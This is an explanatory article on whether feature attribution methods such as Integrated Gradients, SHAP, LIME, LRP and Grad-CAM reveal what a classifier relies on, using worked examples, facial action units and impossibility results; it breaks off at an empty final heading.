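# Whether feature attributions reveal what a classifier relies on

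## What relying on a feature means, and how attributions try to measure it

Feature attribution is a family of machine learning techniques for explaining a single output of a trained model. Each technique takes the model and one input, such as a photograph, and gives every part of the input a score that estimates how much it contributed to the output. For images, people usually draw the scores as colours over the picture, called a heatmap. A radiologist might use a heatmap to check whether a tumour detector responds to the tumour, and a psychologist might use one to check whether an emotion classifier responds to the mouth or to the background.

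Researchers disagree about how far a heatmap can support such conclusions, partly because the techniques often disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of six techniques on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two explanations put the features in the same order of importance, and 0 that the two orders are unrelated.) Some of this disagreement may be error, but some arises because the techniques measure different things, and a reader who does not know what a technique measures will misread its heatmap.

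A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into categories, using parameters that a computer has fitted to labelled examples. For a picture of a face, it computes one number per category, say "happy", "angry" and "neutral", and the category with the highest number becomes the label. Each number is an output score, written f(x) below for an input x and one chosen category. Most networks turn the scores into probabilities in a last step, after which the probability of "happy" can go up merely because the score for "angry" went down. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw scores for this reason.

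A feature is any part of the input that someone wants a score for. It can be a pixel, a region of pixels, a column in a table, such as age or income, or a named concept, such as a smile. One can easily overwrite the numbers for a pixel, region or column and run the model again. A smile is much harder to change because it isn't stored separately in the image file, so someone has to make a second picture of the same face that differs only in the smile.

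For faces, the usual vocabulary of named concepts comes from the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides expressions into numbered facial movements called action units (AUs). In AU12, the zygomaticus major muscle pulls the corners of the mouth up and back. In AU6, the muscle around the eye lifts the cheeks. AU12 is typical of happiness, especially together with AU6, according to *Application of facial neuromuscular electrical stimulation (fNMES) in psychophysiological research*, a review of experiments that move the face with small currents. AU4 lowers the eyebrows, and *GorillaFACS*, an adaptation of the system to gorillas, notes that three different muscles produce it in humans. An action unit is therefore a visible movement that need not correspond to a single muscle. It is also not an emotion, since a coder records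 AU12 for both polite and delighted smiles.

### Reliance is a claim about a change

A classifier relies on a feature if changing that feature in a specified way, with the rest of the input held fixed, changes the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study a closely related notion called counterfactual model behaviour, meaning the values that the classifier f takes when feature j moves within some distance δ of its current value.

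Reliance in this sense is a property of the function f, and anyone who can run the model can check it by making the change and comparing the outputs. It is separate from whether the feature predicts the label in the data. A classifier may ignore a timestamp on an X-ray that predicts cancer very well, or respond to a white border that predicts nothing.

Whether a classifier counts as relying on a feature depends heavily on how the feature is changed. Someone testing whether an emotion classifier relies on the mouth could paint the mouth grey, paste in the mouth from a neutral photograph of the same person, or raise the lip corners by one pixel. These are different experiments, and the same classifier may react to the grey paint but not to the one-pixel change. "The model relies on the mouth" could describe the result of any of them, so the claim is clearer if it specifies the change.

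Even after the change is fixed, whether a classifier relies on a feature can be ambiguous. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "happy" if the lip corners or the cheeks are up, and 0 otherwise. If a face has both up, lowering either one alone leaves the output at 1, so neither cue matters when tested alone, but lowering both changes the output to 0. If the face starts out neutral, raising either one alone changes the output from 0 to 1. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses the same logical structure to criticise tests that delete features one after another, because whichever feature is deleted first looks useless.

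Shapley values, which game theory uses to split a joint payoff among players, are one way to divide the credit. The method adds the cues to the neutral face one at a time and averages each cue's contribution over all possible orders. If the lip corners come first, they raise the output from 0 to 1 and the cheeks then add nothing. In the other order, the cheeks get the whole 1. Each cue therefore averages 0.5.

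That is a sensible way to share credit, but no change to either cue in this face moves the output by 0.5. Two quite different classifiers also produce the same pair of scores, as the table shows.

| | Either cue is enough | Each cue adds a half | Both cues are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with no cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one cue | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output with both cues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
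| Shapley value of each cue, both present | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in output when one cue goes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

You cannot tell from the Shapley values alone whether removing the smile would leave the output unchanged, halve it, or reduce it to zero. The arithmetic is right in all three columns, but it is a mistake to infer from a cue's half share of the credit how much the output would change without that cue.

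### What the input is compared with

The calculation above used the neutral face as its baseline. A baseline is the reference input, or distribution of reference inputs, against which a technique computes its scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people who blame an outcome on a cause already make this kind of comparison, with what would have happened without that cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for image classifiers.

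Many techniques have a property called completeness, which ties the scores to the baseline. It requires the scores to add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. If φᵢ is the score of feature i and b is the baseline, then

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(b)

When the baseline is a distribution, the average output over that distribution replaces f(b). Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features.

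The choice of baseline can change the scores even when the model and its prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness. For a photograph of a face, a black baseline spreads the credit over everything that differs from black, including skin tone and lighting. If the baseline is a neutral photograph of the same person, only the expression gets credit. A heatmap is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline.

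### Slopes: the gradient and Integrated Gradients

The oldest of the six techniques here is the gradient, in the form that Simonyan and colleagues gave it. Close to the image x₀, a straight-line function approximates the classifier:

f(x) ≈ w · x + c, where w = ∂f/∂x at x₀

Each entry of w is the slope of the score with respect to one pixel value. Computing these slopes takes a single backward pass through the network, using the same procedure that computes slopes during training. For a colour image, each pixel has three slopes, and the map keeps the largest of their absolute values. The map shows which pixels need the smallest change to affect the score the most. The method needs no baseline, and its scores don't sum to any particular quantity. Because the map drops the signs, it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

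The weakness of a slope is that it is local. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives x a score of 0. Yet x is the only input, and the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x went back to 0. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the feature has already had its full effect and small changes to it make no difference.

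Integrated Gradients, the technique that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by collecting slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at b + α(x − b), dα

In practice, one chooses a baseline and moves from it to the input in small steps, with α running from 0 to 1. One computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each feature's average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. Between 20 and 300 steps are enough. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the gradient along the path gives the total change in the classifier's output.

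In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, where the gradient gave 0. Both scores are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change at x = 2, while Integrated Gradients measures the effect of moving all the way from 0 to 2. With a baseline of 1.5, the whole path would be on the flat part, and Integrated Gradients would also give 0.

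This function also describes the two-cue classifier if x is the number of cues present, so that x = 2 for the face with raised lip corners and raised cheeks. The gradient gives each cue 0, which matches the test that removes them one at a time. Integrated Gradients gives each cue 0.5, which matches the Shapley values. So a classifier may still use a feature that scores zero in a gradient map, and slightly changing a feature that scores high under Integrated Gradients, or removing only that feature, may leave the output unchanged.

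Whatever the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 0 to any pixel whose value equals its baseline value, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. With a black baseline, for example, the pixels of a black pupil always get 0, however the classifier uses them.

Integrated Gradients is appealing partly because of a mathematical argument that it is the only method that satisfies certain reasonable conditions. The original argument was too strong, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. The paper gives four sets of conditions that do single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. One set consists of completeness, linearity, the dummy condition and symmetric monotonicity. Linearity requires that the scores for a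 weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of their scores, and the dummy condition gives a score of 0 to any input that the function does not depend on. Results like these show that anyone who accepts the conditions must accept the method, but they leave open whether scores that meet the conditions measure reliance. Completeness in particular has little to do with reliance, since it only requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a baseline.

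### Removing parts of the input: LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP treat the classifier as a box that one can only feed with inputs, and learn about it by taking parts of the input away. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begins by cutting the picture into patches of similar pixels, called super-pixels. It then makes many copies of the picture in which a random selection of patches is grey, and runs the classifier on each. Finally it fits a simple linear formula g that predicts the classifier's output from the list of patches still present. The fit minimises

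Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered picture, z′ is its list of ones and zeros for patches present and grey, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the formula short. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the altered picture gets further from the original, with D as the distance and σ as the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of g are the scores. They show which few patches, by their presence, best account for the output in the neighbourhood of this picture.

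The user chooses the width σ of LIME's neighbourhood, and on the two-cue classifier that choice determines the result. The four possible faces have no cue, either cue alone, or both. A plain linear fit that weights all four equally gives each cue a coefficient of 0.5, which matches the Shapley values. If σ is so small that the face without any cue hardly counts, the remaining outputs are all 1 and both coefficients shrink towards 0, which matches the one-at-a-time test.

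Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. A classifier that labels sepia photographs as "retro" responds to a tint across the whole picture, which a list of present and missing patches can't express. And if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear formula that fits. For this second problem, they suggest measuring how well g reproduces the classifier on the altered pictures and reporting the result with the explanation.

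SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applies the Shapley calculation to any number of features. For a set F of features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known, and the factor in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. For each of the two cues, the formula adds ½ × (1 − 0) for the ordering in which it comes first and ½ × (1 − 1) for the ordering in which it comes second.

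v(S) is the difficult part, because most classifiers cannot run with some of their inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output over inputs that share the known features. To make the calculation feasible, they offer a shortcut that fills in the missing features from the data as though they were independent of the known ones, which they often are not. The baseline is then a distribution of examples, and the choice of examples affects the scores. Suppose each cue is up in half of the reference faces, independently of the other. The two-cue classifier's average output over these faces is 0.75. That leaves 0.25 to share between the cues, so each gets 0.125, compared with 0.5 when the baseline was the neutral face.

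SHAP scores measure how far an example's features move the output from the average, which can differ sharply from reliance even in the simplest models. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. If a feature has a weight of 5 and a person's value for it is exactly average, SHAP gives it a score of 0, although changing the value by one unit would move the output by 5.

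An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features, which for 20 features means more than a million. Lundberg and Lee therefore connect SHAP to LIME. Both end in a linear formula over present and missing features, and they prove that one particular choice of weights in LIME's fit, without any penalty, returns the Shapley values. For M features of which s are present, the weight is

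(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two has 0.125. Almost empty and almost complete inputs count most, because they show what a feature does on its own and what its loss does to the rest. This version, Kernel SHAP, needs only a sample of the subsets.

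Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agreed on the two cues, but they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the full 1 and x₂ nothing, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley calculation gives each 0.5, because the output is 0 if either input is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Each result reflects a different aspect of reliance. The Integrated Gradients score of 0 for x₂ reflects that a small change to x₂ has no effect, while the Shapley score of 0.5 reflects that setting x₂ to 0 brings the output to 0.

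### Working backwards through the network: LRP and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, uses the inside of the network. A network computes in layers of units called neurons, each of which adds up weighted values from the layer below and applies a simple function to the sum. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin at the top with the output score and call it relevance. Each neuron j then hands its relevance Rⱼ down to the neurons i that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

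Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the value of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j plus that neuron's constant term. The procedure repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The guiding principle is conservation: the total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, so that the pixel scores add up to f(x). In the heatmap, positive relevance stands for evidence in favour of the category and negative relevance for evidence against it.

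Conservation alone does not determine the scores, and Bach and colleagues stress that they define LRP by constraints that several formulas can meet. The basic rule divides by zⱼ, so it produces enormous values when zⱼ is close to 0. One remedy adds a small number ε to the denominator, which loses some relevance. Another treats positive and negative contributions separately, with shares α and β that add up to 1. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of +3 and −1 and has no constant term. The basic rule gives its two inputs 1.5 and −0.5. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get 1 and 0. With α = β = ½, they get 0.5 each, even though the second input lowered the neuron's value. All three pairs of scores add up to 1, as conservation requires.

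LRP therefore shows how the output score spreads down through the network under the chosen rule. It never changes the input to observe the effect. The two-cue classifier shows the difference. It can consist of a single hidden neuron, h = max(0, 1 − a − b), and an output of 1 − h, where a and b are each 1 when their cue is present. With both cues present, h is 0 and the whole output comes from the constant 1. Under the basic rule, that constant absorbs all the relevance, so both cues get 0. Bach and colleagues also allow the constant's share to be divided equally among the neuron's inputs, and with that option at both layers each cue gets 0.5.

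Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more general objection, that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. This is a serious problem for measuring reliance, because two such networks respond identically to every change of input, so a method that scores them differently must be measuring something other than reliance. Sarpong and Commey are less critical, and consider the standard rules free of this defect for particular families of networks. In one special case, LRP scores depend only on the function. According to Sarpong and Commey, when a network has no constant terms and its neurons output max(0, z), the ε rule scores each pixel by the slope of the output with respect to that pixel, times the pixel's value.

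Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops before it reaches the pixels. It is for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid, called a feature map, that records how strongly its pattern appears at each location. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer, where patterns are complex enough to resemble parts of objects and still have a location. It computes the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every map, and averages the slopes over each map to get one weight per map:

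αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ over cells (i, j) of ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)

where Z is the number of cells. It then adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative totals to 0:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

The heatmap shows the location of patterns that, on average, raise the score for this category. The last step discards evidence against the category, and completeness does not hold. The grid is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture. On a tightly cropped face, that can be large enough to blur the boundary between a lower eyelid and a cheek.

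The averaging step can also discard information. Suppose more activity on the left of a feature map would raise the score and more activity on the right would lower it by the same amount. The average slope is 0, so the whole map drops out of the sum, even though a change on either side would alter the output. Sarpong and Commey describe HiResCAM, a later variant that omits the averaging to be more faithful to the model.

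### Faithful and plausible are different things

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it matches what a person expects to see. An explanation can fail in either way, and the two failures are easy to confuse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist that researchers define and test faithfulness and plausibility separately.

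Zhou and colleagues describe a hospital team that trains a network to detect cancer from X-rays. Some of the images come from a general hospital and some from a cancer centre, which stamps the time in the top-left corner. Far more of the cancer centre's patients have cancer, so a network can do well by using the stamp. If the network relies only on the stamp, an accurate heatmap would highlight the corner, which would look like a malfunction. Radiologists would prefer a heatmap that highlighted the tumour, even though it would misrepresent what the network uses. A team that chose its attribution technique by asking radiologists which maps look best would therefore choose one that hides the network's reliance on the stamp.

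Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in tests of faithfulness, because people who already understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They extend the point to experiments in which people perform better at a task with explanations than without. To show why, they imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

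This distinction weakens some well-known evidence for attribution methods. Lundberg and Lee support SHAP partly with studies showing that it matches human intuition, and Jacovi and Goldberg list that paper among those that blur the distinction. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the bright areas of Grad-CAM maps and compared them with boxes around the actual objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the network's top prediction, the error was 56.5 per cent, against 61.1 per cent for gradient maps on the same network. That is a good result for finding objects but weak evidence of faithfulness, because a network can rely on the background. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients also gives credit to the leaf, which may well help to identify the butterfly.

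An implausible explanation, on the other hand, can be valuable. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94 per cent of new examples correctly. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. These figures make it very believable that the classifier used the word, but they show only that the word could help it tell the two groups apart. The direct check would be to delete the word and see whether the output changes.

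Comparing a heatmap with facial anatomy cannot establish whether the heatmap is faithful. In *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*, Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020) applied LRP to a network that detects action units. They expected a network that detects AU4, the lowering of the brows, to focus near the brows, and they doubted the network where the heatmaps were bright elsewhere. That inference is reasonable only if the heatmap is faithful, since a misplaced bright spot could result from a flaw in the network or in LRP.

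Researchers can also disagree about what faithfulness requires, because "what the model computes" can mean either the function from inputs to outputs, which is all that matters for reliance, or the internal steps that produce the outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the research assumes the first meaning without saying so, treating two models that always make the same predictions as reasoning in the same way. Someone who studies the inner workings of networks may well reject this assumption, and would then not object to LRP giving different scores to two such networks.

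They also identify the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, which one has to make to treat a heatmap as a faithful explanation. The two-cue classifier breaks this assumption, because what the smile contributes depends on the cheeks. No pair of numbers, one per cue, can show that either cue is enough on its own.

Rather than give up on attributions, Jacovi and Goldberg want to measure how faithful a technique is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will always disagree with the model on some inputs, and they consider it unproductive to keep publishing counterexamples. A technique that is unreliable in general might still be good enough for film reviews, say, or for inputs in a region where the model is close to linear. When they wrote, researchers were already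 testing attributions by deleting the highlighted pixels or scrambling the network's weights, among other means.

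## What has been proved about inferring a model's behaviour from attributions

Jacovi and Goldberg thought the field had enough counterexamples, each of which shows only that one technique fails on one model. In January 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues published a more general result in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their theorem covers every technique that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. In the worst case, someone who uses these techniques' scores to predict how a model will respond to a change in a feature does no better than someone who guesses.

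### Scores as evidence in a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test so that they can compare the user with someone who guesses. The user sees the scores for one input and must decide whether a claim about the model is true, for example that a small increase in feature j would raise the output. Any rule for turning scores into a yes or a no counts as a test, including a coin toss.

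Two numbers grade the rule. Its sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes when the claim is true, and its specificity is the probability that it answers no when the claim is false. Both refer to the least favourable model in the class. A perfect rule has 1 for both. Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. According to the theorem, no rule based on the scores can beat that:

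specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So if a rule never misses a helpful increase, there are also models for which it recommends a harmful one every time.

Completeness and linearity matter because together they fix the scores of some simple models. Take a model that is a sum of functions of one feature each, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … . Linearity lets one score each function separately, and completeness then leaves only one possible value:

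φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − gⱼ(bⱼ)

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, derive the one-feature case of this formula from completeness and the dummy condition. In this case, the score depends only on the function's values at the input and the baseline.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the class of models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour within a distance δ of the current value, it contains models that share this behaviour but differ further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside this δ-neighbourhood.

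The proof then takes two models, one for which the user's claim is true and one for which it is false. It leaves both unchanged within δ of the input, so the claim stays true of the first and false of the second. Farther from the input, it changes them so that their values at the baseline make the scores equal. Any rule that uses the scores to judge the claim therefore returns yes with the same probability p for both models. It is right with probability p about the first and 1 − p about the second, and the bound follows.

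### A worked example with one feature

With a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 1, completeness alone determines the score, which has to be f(1) − f(0). Integrated Gradients, SHAP and every other complete technique agree. Here are three models:

| Model | Score | Slope at x = 1 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | +1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
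| 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 |
| x² − x | 0 | +1 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.11 |

Suppose a model outputs a credit score, and an applicant with x = 1 wants to raise it. Relative to a baseline of x = 0, the feature has an attribution of 1 under both the model x and the model 3x − 2x², but a small increase in x raises the credit score under the first and lowers it under the second. Under x² − x, the attribution is 0, yet a small increase still raises the credit score. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the input. For 3x − 2x², the slope falls steadily from 3 to −1, and the average of 1 doesn't show that the slope changes sign.

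These three aren't special cases. For any numbers a and s, the model

f(x) = a·x + (s − a)(x² − x)

has a score of a and a slope of s at x = 1. Knowing the score therefore leaves the slope completely open.

The score does correctly predict the effect of one change, moving x all the way back to the baseline of 0, so the theorem has to exclude the baseline from the neighbourhood.

The same thing can happen with faces. Suppose the input is a photograph of someone smiling, the baseline is a neutral photograph of the same person, and t is the proportion of the smiling photograph in a blend of the two, from 0 for neutral to 1 for the full smile. The pixel scores add up to the difference in the "happy" output between the two photographs. If the output along the blend is 3t − 2t², that total is 1, although a slightly weaker smile would get a higher "happy" output. This could happen if most smiles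 in the training data were moderate.

### Slopes and repeated queries

The gradient has the correct sign in all three rows of the table, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the change in x is small enough. If the slope is s and changes by at most M per unit of x, its sign correctly predicts whether any change smaller than 2|s|/M raises or lowers the output. For 3x − 2x² at x = 1, that limit is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. As x decreases from 1, the output stays above its starting value of 1 until x reaches 0.5, where it returns to 1, and any further decrease takes it below 1.

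Bilodeau and colleagues' other remedy is to repeatedly change the feature and rerun the model. Once the user has specified exactly what they want to know, this can outperform more complex attribution techniques. It may not take many runs. If at least a tenth of the values within δ would noticeably change the output, the chance that 44 random trials all miss them is at most 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.97 per cent. Integrated Gradients takes a similar number of gradient steps.

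Those steps cover every feature at once, however, whereas the 44 trials cover only one. Testing each pixel of a 224 by 224 image this way would take more than two million runs. Repeated queries are therefore practical for a dozen columns in a table or a handful of facial regions, but a whole image would require some way of choosing what to test. Even if a heatmap is not proof on its own, it could help with that choice.

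### The experiments on trained networks

A worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied networks trained on real tabular and image data. They looked at recourse, where the applicant needs to find out which way to move a feature, and at spurious feature detection, which means deciding whether the output responds to a feature at all.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP often came close to random guessing on these tasks, although results differed between tabular data and images. These experiments show that the methods can fail even on functions that weren't designed to make them fail, but they don't establish how often this happens in general.

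The theorem treats each feature separately, so for images of faces it concerns single pixels. Changing one pixel rarely moves the output much, and hardly anyone wants to know about one, whereas a table column such as income can move the output a lot and may be something a person wants to change. Someone who adds up the scores over the mouth is asking about many pixels that change together. Errors in the individual scores might cancel out, but the blended smile shows that they might not, so the theorem gives no reason to trust the sum.

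### How much the worst case matters

Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case measures here. A rule could be right about nearly every network that training produces and still satisfy the bound, because a single pair of models in the class can be enough to force it. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this objection with an average-case result. Such a result depends on how the models are distributed, as the quadratic models above illustrate. If a and s are drawn independently, the score carries no information about the slope even on average. If a and s tend to be close, the score carries a good deal of information about the slope.

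Taimeskhanov and Garreau work out when they are close. For any technique that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy condition, and any smooth model, they show that

φ(x) = slope at x × (x − b) + remainder

If the technique's scores also change only gradually as the model changes, the remainder is at most L × d × M / 2, where d is the number of features, M measures the model's strongest curvature, and L measures how strongly the scores change with the model. For a linear model, M is 0, so the remainder is 0 and dividing the score by x − b gives the exact slope. In the one-feature example, 3x − 2x², the slope minus the score is half the curvature, or −4/2 = −2.

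For images, the bound guarantees nothing useful unless the curvature is tiny, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. However, Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite theory and experiments in which Integrated Gradients and similar techniques behave much like the gradient times the input on deep networks. In that case the scores contain information about slopes, but the plain gradient gives that information without multiplying it by the distance from the baseline. Multiplying by that distance can mislead a reader, because a pixel darker than its baseline gets a negative score when brightening it would raise the output.

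An attribution method can drop completeness and still give different models the same score. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the usual conditions too restrictive, so they keep only linearity and build scores up from very simple functions. In their simplest version, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary. With only one feature, the score is f(x). The models x and 3x − 2x² both equal 1 at x = 1, so they get the same score there.

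Sarpong and Commey trace failures of this kind to people using a method for a question it was not designed to answer, so the technique itself may not be to blame. That defence is fair to Integrated Gradients, which was never meant to give the slope at the input, but it helps the loan applicant less, because the applicant's question is an ordinary one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives another impossibility result, with a computer-checked proof: no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once.

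### Shapley values that favour irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, criticise Shapley values on logical grounds. They study classifiers whose features are all 0 or 1. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the same output, however the other features vary. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

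In the two-cue classifier from the previous section, either raised lip corners or raised cheeks are enough for "happy". When both are present, each cue is a minimal sufficient set, so both are relevant, even though removing either one alone does not change the prediction. An irrelevant feature can never change the prediction by itself, so the classifier does not rely on it at that input.

Huang and Marques-Silva show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value even when there are only three features, although early advocates of Shapley values promised a score of 0 for features without influence on the prediction. In Huang and Marques-Silva's example, the output copies the second feature if the first is 1 and the third if the first is 0. At the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and the values of the first two features guarantee it. The third feature is therefore irrelevant,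 yet its Shapley value is 1/8 when all eight possible inputs are equally likely.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a case in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. The classifier outputs 1 if the first of four features is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Changing any one of the last three features changes the output to 1, while changing only the first leaves it at 0. The Shapley value of the first feature is 0.1719, and that of each of the others is −0.1198.

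This result comes from averaging over inputs. The mean output over all 16 inputs is 3/16. The output can be 1 only if the first feature is 0, so fixing that feature at 0 doubles the mean to 3/8. The Shapley calculation assigns part of this increase to the first feature, even though the output for this particular input is 0 and would still be 0 if that feature were 1.

Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common these cases are by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features at each of the 16 inputs. The share of inputs in the last column is calculated from their counts.

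| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than 0 | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a score of 0 | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The middle column counts a function even if it fails at only one of its 16 inputs, so the last column better reflects the risk for a single explanation. That column still shows a wrong order in one case out of ten, which is a lot for a method meant to rank features. However, most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that training would be unlikely to produce, and real data never make all inputs equally likely.

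The critics have answered some of these objections. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the wrong ranking can occur with any number of features, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the complaints that the examples are too artificial and that other definitions of Shapley values exist. The problem also isn't limited to models that output 0 or 1. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two features that outputs 1 whenever the first is 1. If the first is 0, it outputs 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second. At the input (1, 1), only changing the first feature can change the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and the second feature's is 0.25. Learning the first feature's value raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if the second is still unknown, and lowers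 it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is already known, so the two contributions cancel.

A defender of SHAP can accept all of this arithmetic, because in each example the scores correctly divide the difference between this output and the average output among the features. The dispute is over whether people who ask why a model made a prediction want to know about that difference. The examples do show that someone who wants to know what would change the prediction should not use these scores.

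In practice, the SHAP software only approximates Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the two on small decision trees from six datasets, where exact calculation is feasible. The software put all the features in the correct order for 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.5 per cent. For 70 per cent of the inputs, it put at most eight pairs of features in the wrong order.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), themselves critics of Shapley values, argue in *The Explanation Game* for keeping the calculation but changing the quantity it divides among the features. v(S) can depend on whether the features in S are sufficient for the prediction, instead of being the average output when those features are known. For example, it can be 1 if they are sufficient and 0 if they are not. In the model with outputs of 1, 1.5 and −0.5, this correctly gives the first feature 1 and the second 0.

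This repair ensures that irrelevant features score 0, but it does not remove the ambiguity of the two-cue classifier. Each cue still scores 0.5 whether either one is enough or both are necessary. The repaired scores are also hard to compute, because deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier (*Shapley Revisited*, 2025). Unless P = NP, no efficient method can calculate scores that always give irrelevant features 0, so one would have to estimate them for a large network.

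### Backward rules that lose the later layers

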